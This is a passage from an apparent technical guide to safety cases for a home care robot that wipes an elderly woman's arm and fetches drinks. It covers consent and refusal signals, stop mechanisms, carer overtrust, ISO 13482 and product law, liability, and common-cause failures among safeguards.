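If a robot will be wiping the arm of a woman with dementia, the provider should ask for her consent more than once. Before installation, on a day when she is thinking clearly, she and her daughter can discuss what she would want on days when she isn't. Each morning, the carer checks that she recognises the robot and is comfortable with it. Before each wipe, the robot shows her the pad and asks whether it may go ahead. A later no always overrides an earlier yes, and silence counts as no. Some people with dementia say yes out of politeness, so an action is better evidence than a spoken yes. For example,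 if she lays her forearm on the armrest after seeing the pad, she has probably understood the offer.

She may also insist that she never agreed. The participants in Wang and colleagues' study mostly sided with the robot in such a dispute, and a carer reading the robot's log might do the same. She is entitled to refuse now, even if the log shows that she agreed five minutes ago.

Refusal is often physical. She might pull her arm back, stiffen, push at the pad, close her fist or turn her face away. The robot can measure a pull or a push directly. A turned head is harder to interpret, because she may just be looking at the television.

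A robot that treats every ambiguous sign as a refusal will stop too often. If it wrongly detects a refusal in 2% of strokes and a wipe takes six strokes, it will needlessly interrupt about 11% of wipes (1 − 0.98⁶). After each pause, the carer has to go to the living room and press the button, and if they don't come, the wipe counts as abandoned. To meet the top claim's limit of one needless refusal or abandonment in 50 without relying on the carer, the robot could wrongly detect a refusal in at most about one stroke in 300. A practical compromise is to stop at once for any pull or push, but to respond to a turned head by finishing the stroke and asking again before the next.

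Carers may disagree about whether a refusal should count. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes an earlier study of a bathroom camera that watches for falls. Medical staff wanted to respect a person's request to stop filming, while caregivers saw watching as part of their duty, even if it meant some loss of dignity. Two conscientious people could therefore give a robot opposite instructions. For wiping, the developer can settle this in advance by making sure nobody can override the woman's refusal from a phone, since washing her forearm can wait.

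### Stopping without a voice or a button

A study group of the engineering body IEEE recommends that people be able to interrupt everything a humanoid does, according to Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots*. Mint's *All alone with a robot* calls for a physical off switch and describes a humanoid that lost its connection and collapsed at a Beijing conference in 2026. Staff had to pin it down to turn it off. A switch on the robot's body is essential for carers, but someone who can't lift a hand can't use it.

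If a person can't reliably signal a robot to stop, it is often better to reverse the signal, so that the robot moves only while the person is telling it to. Someone with a little grip could hold a soft bulb, and the robot would stop if they let go or clenched it in pain. For feeding, the signal could be leaning towards the spoon. If the person falls asleep, becomes confused or forgets the signal, the robot stops approaching. The drawback is that if the person's hand tires halfway through a meal, the robot will keep stopping.

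Someone who can move only their head could stop the robot with a switch beside the cheek. If they can move only their eyes, a camera could detect a long blink, but it could fail because of glasses, tears or poor light, so a carer should stay in the room with a stop button. Whatever the signal, the person should practise it when nothing is wrong. If the robot is holding someone up, the signal must make it return them to the chair or bed in a controlled way instead of freezing.

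### Startle, dependence and attachment

A robot can injure someone by surprising them. A woman with poor balance, for example, may step suddenly and fall. Menon and Holthaus cite studies in which people found robots that came too close threatening or irritating, though they let robots they liked come closer. The robot should approach her from the front by the same route each time, make a soft continuous sound, and wait about 1.5 m away until she looks at it. Familiarity will help only up to a point, because on some mornings she may not remember having met the robot.

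Dependence builds up more slowly. Suppose she used to make ten 12 m round trips a day, and the robot takes over eight of them. She now walks 96 m less each day, or about 35 km less a year. Some of those trips were risky, but they were also exercise. Zhong and Schmiedel similarly worry that letting a robot turn on the light could reduce residents' mental stimulation and gradually erode their autonomy.

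One remedy, based on reablement, is for the robot to carry the cup on good days while she walks to the kitchen with both hands on her frame. This keeps her moving and removes the most dangerous part of the trip, carrying something with one hand off the frame. The robot would also be moving near her far more often while she walks, so the developer would need to test this as a separate task.

Attachment to a robot can lead people to hide problems. The law scholar Ryan Calo warns that people will bond with appealing home robots, possibly at the expense of their safety, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026). This is an opinion piece, but attachment still belongs on the list of hazards. A woman fond of her robot might hide a bruise for fear that someone will take the robot away. The carer should check her skin as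 well as ask about it, and the family needs a plan for when the robot is taken away.

### When carers look in less often

Carers may start to rely on the robot to keep watch. In the MammoBot analysis, trusting the automation too much was a common user error. Menon and Holthaus note that Care-O-bot has no sensors at its arm joints to prevent crush injuries, so it needs constant monitoring whenever it uses its arms around people. Few people could maintain that monitoring through a hundred uneventful sessions.

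Suppose the carer used to look into the living room every 10 minutes and now looks in every 30. If the woman falls at a random moment, the average wait before someone finds her rises from 5 minutes to 15. Even if the robot prevented half her falls, she would spend 50% more time on the floor over a year. An alarm that detects falls could shorten the wait, but if it runs on the robot, a flat battery would disable both while the carer still relied on them.

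The care recipient may wait as well. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* raises the possibility that people in a burning building will wait for a robot before leaving. The woman might likewise wait for her robot to respond to a smoke alarm that it cannot recognise.

The overtrust experiments did not follow carers over months, so they can't show how large this effect would be in a home, and the provider has to measure it there.

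### What carers and residents say

Zhong and Schmiedel spoke to 23 people at a nursing home (five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders) about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and accompany them there. The researchers asked what mattered at each stage of the journey, then had participants choose three values from a set of 14 cards. Participants raised safety, trust, care, privacy and autonomy, which sometimes conflicted. They also raised calmness and collaboration, which Zhong and Schmiedel consider under-researched. Calmness directly affects safety here, because a resident who feels hurried along a corridor is more likely to stumble.

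The 2026 study *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* used an online survey with some open questions to ask 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with walking. The caregivers were generally positive, particularly about using robots for logistics and physically demanding work. They hoped for a lighter workload, less risk and more autonomy for patients, and worried about dependability, human oversight and jobs. But in some of the physically demanding work, such as moving patients into bed, a mechanical failure could do serious harm.

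Studies like these can add hazards to the list and show what people would not accept. They can't show how often a robot injures anyone, because the participants were judging planned or described robots. Even if all 298 caregivers had used one for a month without an injury, we could only conclude from the rule of three that the rate was below about 1% a month, or roughly 11% a year. The top claim allows 0.1% a year for injuries that need hospital treatment. Interviews would also miss a skin tear that nobody noticed, and people who dislike robots or have advanced dementia are probably less likely to take part.

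### Three claims to test

The table turns three of these concerns into claims about the example household. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can stop a wipe on a bad day | Time from her first sign of refusal to the pad leaving her skin | At most 1 second in all 60 trials | On 12 days that the carer rates as bad, she shows five times how she would make the robot stop, with a nurse present; two people who know her time each attempt from video |
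| The carer stays attentive | Time between visits to the living room, and response to test alerts | Average gap at most 10% longer than before the robot came; at least 18 of 20 alerts answered in person within 2 minutes | A door sensor records visits from two weeks before installation; the robot sends unannounced alerts over six months, with the carer's prior agreement |
| She keeps walking | Daily distance, and speed across the living room | Four-week average distance at least 90% of the earlier level; speed down by no more than 0.1 m/s | A counter on her frame records distance; the carer times her usual Monday walk |

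If the pad moves at 5 cm/s, a 1-second delay means 5 cm of unwanted wiping, the same length of drag that the hazard analysis allows. Sixty successes would put the failure rate below 5% if the trials were independent, but five attempts on the same afternoon are not. If each bad day counts as one trial, 12 successes are still consistent with failure on up to 22% of bad days. The carer therefore needs to keep recording real refusals once supervised use begins. If the woman is too confused to show how she would stop the robot, the testers must count that as a failure rather than discard the day, because the test is meant to cover her worst days.

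The carer will know about the door sensor and may visit more often at first, so it is better to examine the later months. There should be less than one alert a week, because a carer who gets frequent false alarms would learn to ignore real ones.

A drop in walking is the hardest result to interpret, since dementia and age could cause it even if the robot played no part. If her distance falls below the threshold, a physiotherapist should see her first. If walking is still safe for her, the robot could then stop fetching drinks for two weeks while the carer walks with her to the kitchen. If her distance stays higher after the accompanied walks end, the robot was probably doing too much for her.

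## The institutional layer: standards, law and care providers

The tests of the relationship layer depend on a carer to time the woman's walk every Monday, check her skin and answer the robot's alerts. If that carer leaves and nobody takes over, several claims in the safety case are no longer true, even though the robot works as well as before.

### How a good robot becomes unsafe

Suppose the care provider buys cheaper replacement wiping pads that are 1 cm thicker than the originals. The arm still comes down to the same height, so the thicker pad compresses the spring behind it by an extra 1 cm. With a spring stiffness of 200 N/m, the pad presses 2 N harder on the skin, where the developer allowed 4 N.

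A provider's growth can weaken the safety case in a similar way. The top claim is that someone on call can reach the woman within 15 minutes. Suppose one carer is on call for ten homes, each home calls once a week, and each call takes 45 minutes including travel. The carer is then busy for 7.5 of the week's 98 waking hours, or about 8%. If the provider grows to 40 homes without hiring anyone, the carer will already be busy with another call for about 31% of the woman's calls.

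The safety case therefore needs claims about the organisation, with evidence that a reviewer can check. The details here are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Everyone who checks in for a wipe can free her from the robot | Observed practice on this model every six months, including agency staff |
| The robot has the parts and condition that the tests assumed | Dated checks of the spring, pad and brakes, and a list of approved parts |
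| She is still washed and still gets drinks when the robot fails | Results from days when the manager switches it off without warning |
| A named person can withdraw the robot the same day | A rehearsal, and a deputy for nights and holidays |
| She, her daughter and the carer can complain to someone other than the supplier | A log of complaints and outcomes, and a method that doesn't need speech |

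Authority to withdraw the robot is of little use unless someone else can take over its work. A manager who knows that nobody else can fetch the woman's drinks this weekend will be tempted to leave the robot running until Monday, even if its safety is in doubt. The manager should also be able to withdraw the robot without permission from whoever has to justify its cost.

In England, regulations made in 2014 under the Health and Social Care Act 2008 already require registered care providers to give safe care, maintain their equipment, employ enough competent staff and handle complaints. A family that buys a robot and employs its own carer is not a registered provider, so nobody inspects its arrangements.

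Factories have guidance for organisations that use robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes an American standard on what users must do to operate mobile robots safely day to day. The nearest equivalent for care is ISO 31101, published in 2023, which sets out safety management for organisations that provide services with robots. A care provider could use it as a checklist, but would still have to decide what to do when a resident hides a bruise.

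### What ISO 13482 covers

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots of this kind. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots (such as the one in the running example), physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. For each type, the standard lists the significant hazards and gives requirements for reducing them through design, protective measures and instructions. It allows for physical contact and for users of any age or capability.

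It does not apply to toys, military robots, industrial robots, robots that fly or travel on water, or robots that move faster than 20 km/h. It also excludes robots that are medical devices, which matters far more for assistive robots.

ISO acknowledges that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits in collisions existed in 2014. Developers fill this gap with the contact limits for factory robots. But BSI's *Robotics. Safety requirements Industrial robots* (2025), the British edition of the first part of ISO 10218, excludes healthcare robots, aids for physically impaired people, service robots and consumer products. A developer can use the factory limits and argue for them in the safety case, but cannot claim that the robot conforms to a standard that excludes it.

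### What the revision changes

BSI's *Robotics*, a notice from Britain's national standards body, explains why the 2014 edition needs replacing. When the committee wrote it, there was little experience of service robots in real use. The committee paid too little attention to the differences between types of robot and, for some requirements, to the parts manufacturers could buy. The revision is meant to draw on manufacturers' experience of certification. This should make the requirements easier to meet, but requirements that suit the available parts may not be strict enough to protect someone with osteoporosis.

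ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft sent to national bodies for comment, widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in homes and businesses, whether fixed, mobile or wearable. It has a chapter on wearable robots, a section on cyber security and data privacy, and a mandatory annex on how reliably safety functions must perform. It applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one is within its scope. It still excludes medical devices, and it has no requirements for transporting people, although person carriers were one of the three types of robot in the 2014 edition.

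The policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee finds the update inadequate. According to a summary of his article in IEEE Spectrum, the update has no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms that might deal with the complexities of people and robots working together. This criticism is fair if it refers to hazards such as a woman stepping back from an approaching robot. It would be too broad if applied to the whole draft, which has verification clauses for most hazards and an example method for measuring braking distance. ISO has no power to enforce its standards, so enforcement is up to governments and customers.

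### Whether the new edition is out

The revision has taken longer than planned. The record of the 2024 draft gives a publication date of 22 March 2026, but in June ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still described the text as a final draft in the approval phase. The new edition does not appear in ISO's list of standards published in July (ISO, 2026), or in the June and July lists of new European standards from CEN, the European standards body (CEN, 2026).

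Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already advertises a webinar on the "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard". The testing company may have expected publication in 2026, but the publishers' own lists are stronger evidence, and they show that the 2014 edition was still current at the start of August 2026. A developer should check ISO's catalogue on the day it writes the claim and name the edition in the safety case.

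Other standards may matter too. BSI's January 2026 draft, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use*, contains particular safety requirements for household robots. The robot in the example could plausibly fall within both.

### What conformity proves

An ISO 13482 certificate is good evidence that someone examined the robot against a recognised list of hazards, including unstable loads, battery faults and unexpected restarts. A developer who ignored the standard would have to identify these hazards alone.

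If the Official Journal of the European Union (EU) cites a standard under a particular law, regulators presume that a product made to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Publication by ISO alone doesn't create this presumption. The 2024 draft has one annex mapping it to the old EU machinery law and another mapping it to the new one, so the developer needs to check which edition the Journal cites, and under which law.

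A certificate of conformity doesn't show that the robot suits a particular user or that anyone will come when it stops. The safety case should cite the certificate under its claims about the machine, and record which version the assessor examined and every assumption the assessor made about the user.

### Which law applies

The law that governs a robot depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning what the manufacturer says it is for. Regulators determine this from the label, instructions and advertising, so one sentence on a website can change which laws apply. The table lists the main product safety laws.

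| Type of product | EU | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | General Product Safety Regulation, since 13 December 2024 | General Product Safety Regulations 2005 | Consumer Product Safety Act; no general approval before sale |
| Machine | Machinery Directive; from 20 January 2027, Machinery Regulation | Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 | No general federal approval; workplace safety law protects employees |
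| Medical device | Medical Device Regulation, since 26 May 2021 | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, enforced by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

These categories can overlap. In the EU, a robot sold to families may be both a consumer product and a machine, and a medical device that is also a machine must meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical ones.

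The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess any machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function. It is debatable whether this includes a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The developer of the example robot can largely avoid the question by keeping safety functions out of the learned policy, which is also good engineering.

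The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including AI used as a safety component in products that need independent assessment under certain other laws. The duties were originally due to apply to such products from 2 August 2027. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028, and to handle AI in machinery through the Machinery Regulation instead of applying the AI Act to it directly. Medical devices that need independent assessment remain under the Act. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that exploits someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A companion robot that used a lonely man's attachment to sell him things could come close to breaching this ban.

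European standards to support the AI Act are beginning to appear. CEN's July list includes EN 18286, which covers quality management.

### Does wiping an arm make it a medical device?

In the EU and Great Britain, a medical device is a product with a medical purpose, such as treating a disease or compensating for an injury or disability. The compensation criterion is hard to apply because almost anything an assistive robot does could count. Under the EU's earlier medical device law, the test in guidance was whether there was a direct link between the equipment's corrective function and the individual. Wheelchairs and crutches met this test, but special taps for disabled people did not.

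By that test, wiping the woman's forearm probably doesn't make the robot a medical device, because the robot washes her as a carer would, without correcting anything about her body. The answer would change if the manufacturer advertised the wipe as a treatment for eczema or a way to prevent wound infection.

A robot that steadies someone with poor balance as they walk is probably a medical device, because it does the same job as a walking frame, which is one. ISO 13482 would then no longer apply, and the developer would have to use medical standards such as the IEC 60601 series on electrical equipment and ISO 14971 on risk management. CEN's June list includes new guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning.

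American law could treat the wipe differently. The FDA's category "daily activity assist device" covers aids for tasks such as dressing, grooming and eating if the maker intends them for medical purposes. A robot might fit this category if it is advertised to patients who cannot wash themselves, but might not if it is advertised as a household helper. The FDA puts these aids in its lowest risk class and generally exempts them from review before sale. It puts powered exoskeletons, which support or move the legs, in a higher class.

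Some products can be sold as medical devices without being examined by an independent expert. In the EU, patient hoists and powered wheelchairs are usually in the lowest class, where the manufacturer declares conformity itself. A steadying robot might well be in the same class, though a claim to rehabilitate patients could move it to a higher one. Medical device rules also require a clinical evaluation and continued monitoring after sale, and both would be useful for the example robot whatever its legal status.

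Manufacturers have a reason to word their claims so that their robots aren't classed as medical devices, but the safety case should be based on how people will actually use the robot. If its arm is at handrail height, people will hold on to it for support, and a "not a walking aid" warning in the manual won't prevent a fall. A care provider that deliberately uses the robot to steady people, against the manufacturer's instructions, may also take on some of the manufacturer's legal duties.

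### One robot, two safety cases

The English health service divides this work through two standards on the clinical safety of health IT. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the system into use. Each party must appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a hazard log and write its own safety case. The deploying organisation starts from the manufacturer's case and adds the hazards created by its own staff, buildings and other systems.

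These standards probably don't cover most of the example robot. They apply to products that provide electronic information for health or social care, which could include the app that shows the carer an alert but is unlikely to include an arm with a wiping pad. DCB0160 is also written for health organisations, so it is doubtful whether it binds a private home care company. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a provider should check the current versions before relying on them.

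A developer and a care provider can still adopt the same division by contract. For the running example, it might look like this.

| Claim | The manufacturer shows | The care provider shows |
|---|---|---|
| The pad presses with no more than 4 N | Test results for the spring with approved pads | It buys only those pads and checks the spring |
| The robot wipes only when someone has checked in | The check-in works and nobody can bypass it from a phone | The person who checks in stays in the home |
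| Someone reaches her within 15 minutes | The alert goes out, and a lost connection raises an alarm | Response times from its own records |
| She matches the person in the claim | Which skin, balance and memory it assumed | An assessment of her, repeated as she changes |
| An update keeps the evidence valid | What changed and which tests it repeated | Nobody uses the new version until someone has reviewed it |

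Dividing the safety case between the manufacturer and the care provider works because each argues for the part it controls. The manufacturer covers matters such as braking delay, which the provider can't measure, and leaves the staff rota to the provider because it can't know it.

A manufacturer that hasn't solved a problem can also transfer the hazard to the care provider by writing an instruction such as "the carer must ensure that her arm is still". The provider should therefore list every hazard transferred to it and refuse any that its staff cannot realistically control. Somebody must also read the manufacturer's and provider's safety cases together. If the manufacturer assumes that carers inspect the pad daily and the provider assumes that the robot detects wear, each case can look complete even though nobody checks the pad.

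When a family buys the robot directly, there may be no care provider involved, and the family is unlikely to write a safety case. The manufacturer then has to cover installation, training and emergency response itself, or limit its safety claim to tasks that stay safe without them.

### Who pays after an injury

If the thicker pad tears the woman's skin, she can claim against the manufacturer for a defective product or against the provider for careless maintenance, and each will probably blame the other.

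The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product, and the manufacturer can be liable for a defect that comes from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update. A court deciding whether a robot was defective considers the needs of the group of people it was meant for. A manufacturer that sells to frail people therefore can't defend a robot by showing that it would have been safe for a healthy adult.

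Great Britain also has strict liability for defective products, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it is less clear how that Act treats software supplied on its own. In the United States, the rules vary by state. A claim against the care provider usually requires showing that it failed to take reasonable care.

These rules affect what people write down. Under the EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case, and if the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to keep records of forces, software versions and stops. A dated record of the pad check protects a care provider, but a note reading "robot seemed rough again today" could help the other side. A nervous manager may therefore discourage staff from writing such notes, even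 though they are among the earliest warnings available to the safety case.

Before installation, the provider should agree with the manufacturer that it will get its own copy of the robot's logs after any injury. Otherwise, the manufacturer may hold the only detailed account of what happened. The logs will still omit some harms, such as the woman's dread of being wiped. The EU directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so neither party has much financial reason to record that dread. The safety case has to require a separate record of it.

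### Should standards be binding?

Carole Franklin directs standards development at A3, an American trade association for automation. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, she describes standards as voluntary agreements that companies have to follow once customers or regulators demand certification. She adds that ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, and that a shared standard spares companies from redesigning a product for each country.

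Her argument is stronger for factories than for homes. A car maker that buys 200 robots can insist on a certificate and employ engineers who understand it. A daughter who buys one robot online may not know that ISO 13482 exists, and a company that skips certification can charge her less.

The best argument against making a standard compulsory is that standards go out of date. A law requiring every robot to follow the text of ISO 13482 would have tied developers to a 2014 document while learned policies were arriving. József Sárosi's review of research on humanoid safety also found that key safety standards lag behind technical advances. Franklin's own project, which covers industrial mobile robots that fall over if they lose power, began in May 2025 and aims to finish around May 2028. She calls that fast, but companies are already selling humanoids for care.

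EU machinery law makes the safety objectives compulsory but leaves the standard voluntary, so a developer can depart from the standard by showing that another method meets the same objective. This flexibility suits a robot whose software changes often. For care robots, it would make sense to add a few fixed duties that don't depend on the technology, such as a way for the person to stop the robot, records that are preserved after an injury, and a named organisation that must respond when the robot fails. The cost would fall hardest on small manufacturers and providers, but without these duties the person receiving care bears the risk.

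### Who should sit on the committee?

The members of ISO's robotics committee are national standards bodies. ISO lists 33 participating members and 10 observers. A draft standard needs approval from at least 75% of the members voting. An older or disabled person who wants to influence the text usually has to go through a national committee, where most of the work is unpaid and technical. BSI invites comments on its website about the proposal to revise ISO 13482, but anyone who wants to compare the proposal with the existing 79-page edition must buy that edition for 204 Swiss francs.

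There are two objections to giving such people seats. Much of the text concerns matters like brake circuits, where living with a disability gives no special insight. Also, one wheelchair user cannot speak for people with dementia, and a committee might treat that person's presence as approval from everyone. These are good reasons to choose carefully what to ask, but they don't justify leaving the decisions to engineers alone, because standards also contain the judgements that Lee questions, about whose body and pace count as normal.

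In July 2026 ISO registered a committee draft on measuring "normal and steady walking speed" for use in design. If the people measured are mostly healthy adults, a developer could follow the finished standard and still build a robot that gives someone who walks more slowly too little time at a doorway.

Reserving paid places for older and disabled people would help, as would separate sessions for those who can't manage a two-day meeting. A group of people who use walking frames could decide how long a robot should wait at a door, and engineers could then decide how reliably its sensors must detect that the doorway is clear.

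## Joining the layers into one argument and reviewing it

The developer and the care provider now have force measurements, detector results, records of refusals and a staff rota. None of these alone supports the top claim. A reviewer has to see how they fit together and where the evidence in one layer depends on something another layer is supposed to provide.

### The assembled case

This is a shortened version of the case for the running example. The robot, the household and the evidence are all invented. For each layer, it lists the main evidence and one assumption about each of the other layers.

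- Top claim: for six months, this robot can fetch listed objects for this woman and wipe her forearms in her home, within the stated limits on death, injury, skin tears and needless refusals.
  - Mechanical subclaim: the robot's forces, stability and stopping keep injuries within those limits.
    - Evidence: pressing and sideways forces on a manikin; 2,190 provoked snatches in which the pad lifted away; stopping distances on her own floors; power cuts at every stage with a dummy in place.
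    - Assumes about the model layer: the gripper never carries anything sharp.
    - Assumes about the relationship layer: she does not use the robot as a handrail.
    - Assumes about the institutional layer: staff fit only approved pads.
  - Model subclaim: the robot usually chooses suitable actions, and the guard limits the harm when it doesn't.
    - Evidence: missed approaches, reported separately for lamplight, blankets and people on the floor; "take this away" in many wordings; tests in which the policy sends the guard dangerous commands.
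    - Assumes about the mechanical layer: the brakes act within 0.3 s.
    - Assumes about the relationship layer: she can answer when the robot asks which object she means.
    - Assumes about the institutional layer: the software in her home is the release that the developer tested.
  - Relationship subclaim: she can stop any wipe, and neither she nor the carer relies on the robot for things it cannot do.
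    - Evidence: 60 timed refusals on 12 bad days; the door sensor's record of visits; the distance counter on her walking frame.
    - Assumes about the mechanical layer: pulling away from the pad doesn't hurt her.
    - Assumes about the model layer: the robot treats a pull or a push as a refusal.
    - Assumes about the institutional layer: someone who knows her signs of distress is in the room.
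  - Institutional subclaim: competent people maintain the robot, respond to its alerts and can withdraw it.
    - Evidence: response times; observed practice in freeing her; dated checks of the pad, spring and brakes; a rehearsed withdrawal.
    - Assumes about the mechanical layer: she can wait safely beside a stopped robot for 15 minutes.
    - Assumes about the model layer: the robot detects that it is in trouble and sends an alert.
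    - Assumes about the relationship layer: the carer still takes the alerts seriously.

Each of the 12 assumptions should match a claim or a test result in the layer it concerns, but two don't. The force tests assume that the gripper holds nothing sharp, but no evidence in the model layer shows that the robot would notice a chipped cup. A nurse was in the room during the refusal tests, but the top claim allows the carer to be in the kitchen during a wipe. The nurse could reassure the woman or lift the pad off by hand, which a carer in the kitchen can't do. The developer could repeat the tests with the nurse out of sight, or the provider could require the carer to stay in the room.

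The list leaves out details such as who calibrated the force plate. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends putting such details in separate "confidence arguments", each attached to the claim or evidence it supports. The main argument then contains only things that play a direct part in causing or preventing harm. Mixing the two kinds of argument produces long, rambling documents in which readers lose track of the risks. He also separates the operational claims so that the people running the system can find what they have to keep true.

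### Why the layers cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives a meaningless figure for the risk of injury, because the layers often fail together. For example, if each of the four layers failed once in 100 times, and an injury required all four to fail, multiplying would give one injury in 100 million.

Suppose the robot has two safeguards. One lifts the pad when it detects that the woman's arm has moved, and the other lifts it when the pad strays from its planned path along her arm. Each fails once in every 100 times she snatches her arm away. If the failures are independent, both fail once in every 10,000 times.

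Now suppose that both safeguards use the same camera, and that a tenth of each one's failures happen because a sleeve or a reflection has blinded it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition defeats several safeguards at once. If p is the chance that each safeguard fails and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

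That is about 1 in 930, roughly eleven times the probability if the failures were independent. The woman snatches her arm away about 73 times a year, so the shared camera raises the expected number of double failures from 0.007 to 0.079 a year. The top claim allows 0.1 skin tears a year. If every double failure tore her skin, these failures would account for nearly 80% of that limit.

A third safeguard that used the same camera would hardly help. With the same failure rates, all three would fail in about 1 snatch in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million if they were independent. Replacing one of the original two with a mechanical switch in the pad's mount would help more. If that cut the share of failures they have in common from a tenth to a hundredth, both would fail in about 1 snatch in 5,000.

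β is hard to estimate because few developers have enough records of real faults. It may be close to 1 for two copies of the same software, since both make the same mistake when they receive the same input. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) points out that some failures are neither random nor independent, which undermines statistical arguments from field testing. A column in *Communications of the ACM* similarly argues that redundancy is of limited use against software faults because software connects components in unexpected ways.

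### Looking for shared causes

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power as things that supposedly redundant parts may share. A developer can find these by writing down everything each safeguard needs to work, including people, and looking for anything that appears twice. Causes of failure outside the robot are easier to miss, and they can affect all four layers.

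| Shared cause | Mechanical | Model | Relationship | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An infection makes her suddenly more confused | She pulls away harder than in the tests | Her speech and walk differ from the recordings | She can't show that she wants the robot to stop | The carer is on the phone to a doctor |
| A power cut | The robot can't recharge | The cameras have too little light | She is frightened in the dark | The router is off, so no alert goes out |
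| A software update | The arm moves faster | The policy chooses different actions | The robot's familiar signals change | Staff training describes the old version |
| A new agency carer | The carer fits the wrong pad | A coat on the walking frame hides its markers | The carer misses her signs of refusal | The carer has never practised freeing her |

The infection is the most worrying of these because nobody would find it by studying a wiring diagram. It makes dangerous movements more likely and weakens the safeguards against them on the same day. An average over ordinary days would hide this overlap.

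The software update may also arrive without anyone in the home choosing it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that an outside company that maintains a model may change it without notice, so the system's owner can't assume that the assessed version stays fixed. If the example robot relied on such a model to interpret requests, the provider would need a contract that fixes the version or guarantees enough warning to repeat the tests.

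Once the table is complete, a tester should trigger the causes that are safe to trigger and count how many safeguards each one disables. With a dummy in the armchair, the tester can switch off the router, cover the camera or load the wrong pad. If covering the camera disables three safeguards, the case has fewer independent safeguards than it appears to.

### A guard that shares nothing with the robot

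The nuclear industry has a strict way of dealing with shared causes of failure. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) outlines a safety case for a hypothetical robot boat that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel and must not hit the walls or the contents. The boat has a guard that is "diverse, independent and segregated" from its control system, sensors and motors. Whiskers around the hull press small switches on contact, which cut the power to the propellers. The guard contains no software, so engineers can work out how often it will fail.

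This guard can only stop the boat. An alternative design would let the boat steer away from obstacles, using decision rules that engineers could verify mathematically. The alternative has two detectors, an image classifier and a separate ultrasonic or laser sensor, and reacts if either finds an obstacle. Anderson and Dennis make no safety claim for the classifier because they consider such claims infeasible for machine learning at present. They are reasonably certain the whiskers could already be used, but the alternative needs programming tools that were not mature enough when they wrote.

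Stopping the robot when either detector signals an obstacle reduces missed obstacles but adds false alarms. If each of two detectors needlessly stopped the example robot in 1% of requests, together they would needlessly stop it in about 2%, which is the top claim's entire allowance of 1 needless refusal in 50. Anderson and Dennis also warn that a guard that acts too often wears out, and that operators are tempted to ignore or disable it.

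The boat's design needs one change before it would suit care, because a boat still floats when it loses power, but a robot's arm may rest on the woman's skin. The example robot could have a contact strip around its base that cuts power to the wheels, but its arm would still need the spring that lifts the pad.

British regulators appear to want the same separation. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, including HSE, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Civil Aviation Authority. Participants expected the evidence to include tests showing that the AI and the safety systems are independent. They also wanted a safety case to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings,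 address foreseeable misuse, and show that human operators can intervene. For nuclear robots, they added that the case must specify how the system handles failures without human help.

The example robot must meet both of those last expectations. The carer must be able to intervene during a wipe. When the robot fetches a drink and the woman is home alone, it must handle problems without human help, because she is not a trained operator. The workshop is only a rough guide to what a care regulator would ask for, because it concerned inspection robots, no care regulator spoke, and the report combines the answers without identifying which body gave each one.

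### Three defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. Hawkins calls defeaters "challenges" and distinguishes between rebutting and undercutting challenges. A bruise on the woman's arm after a wipe would rebut the claim that the pad is gentle. Discovering that nobody had calibrated the force plate would undercut the claim, because the readings would no longer show that the pad is gentle, even if it is.

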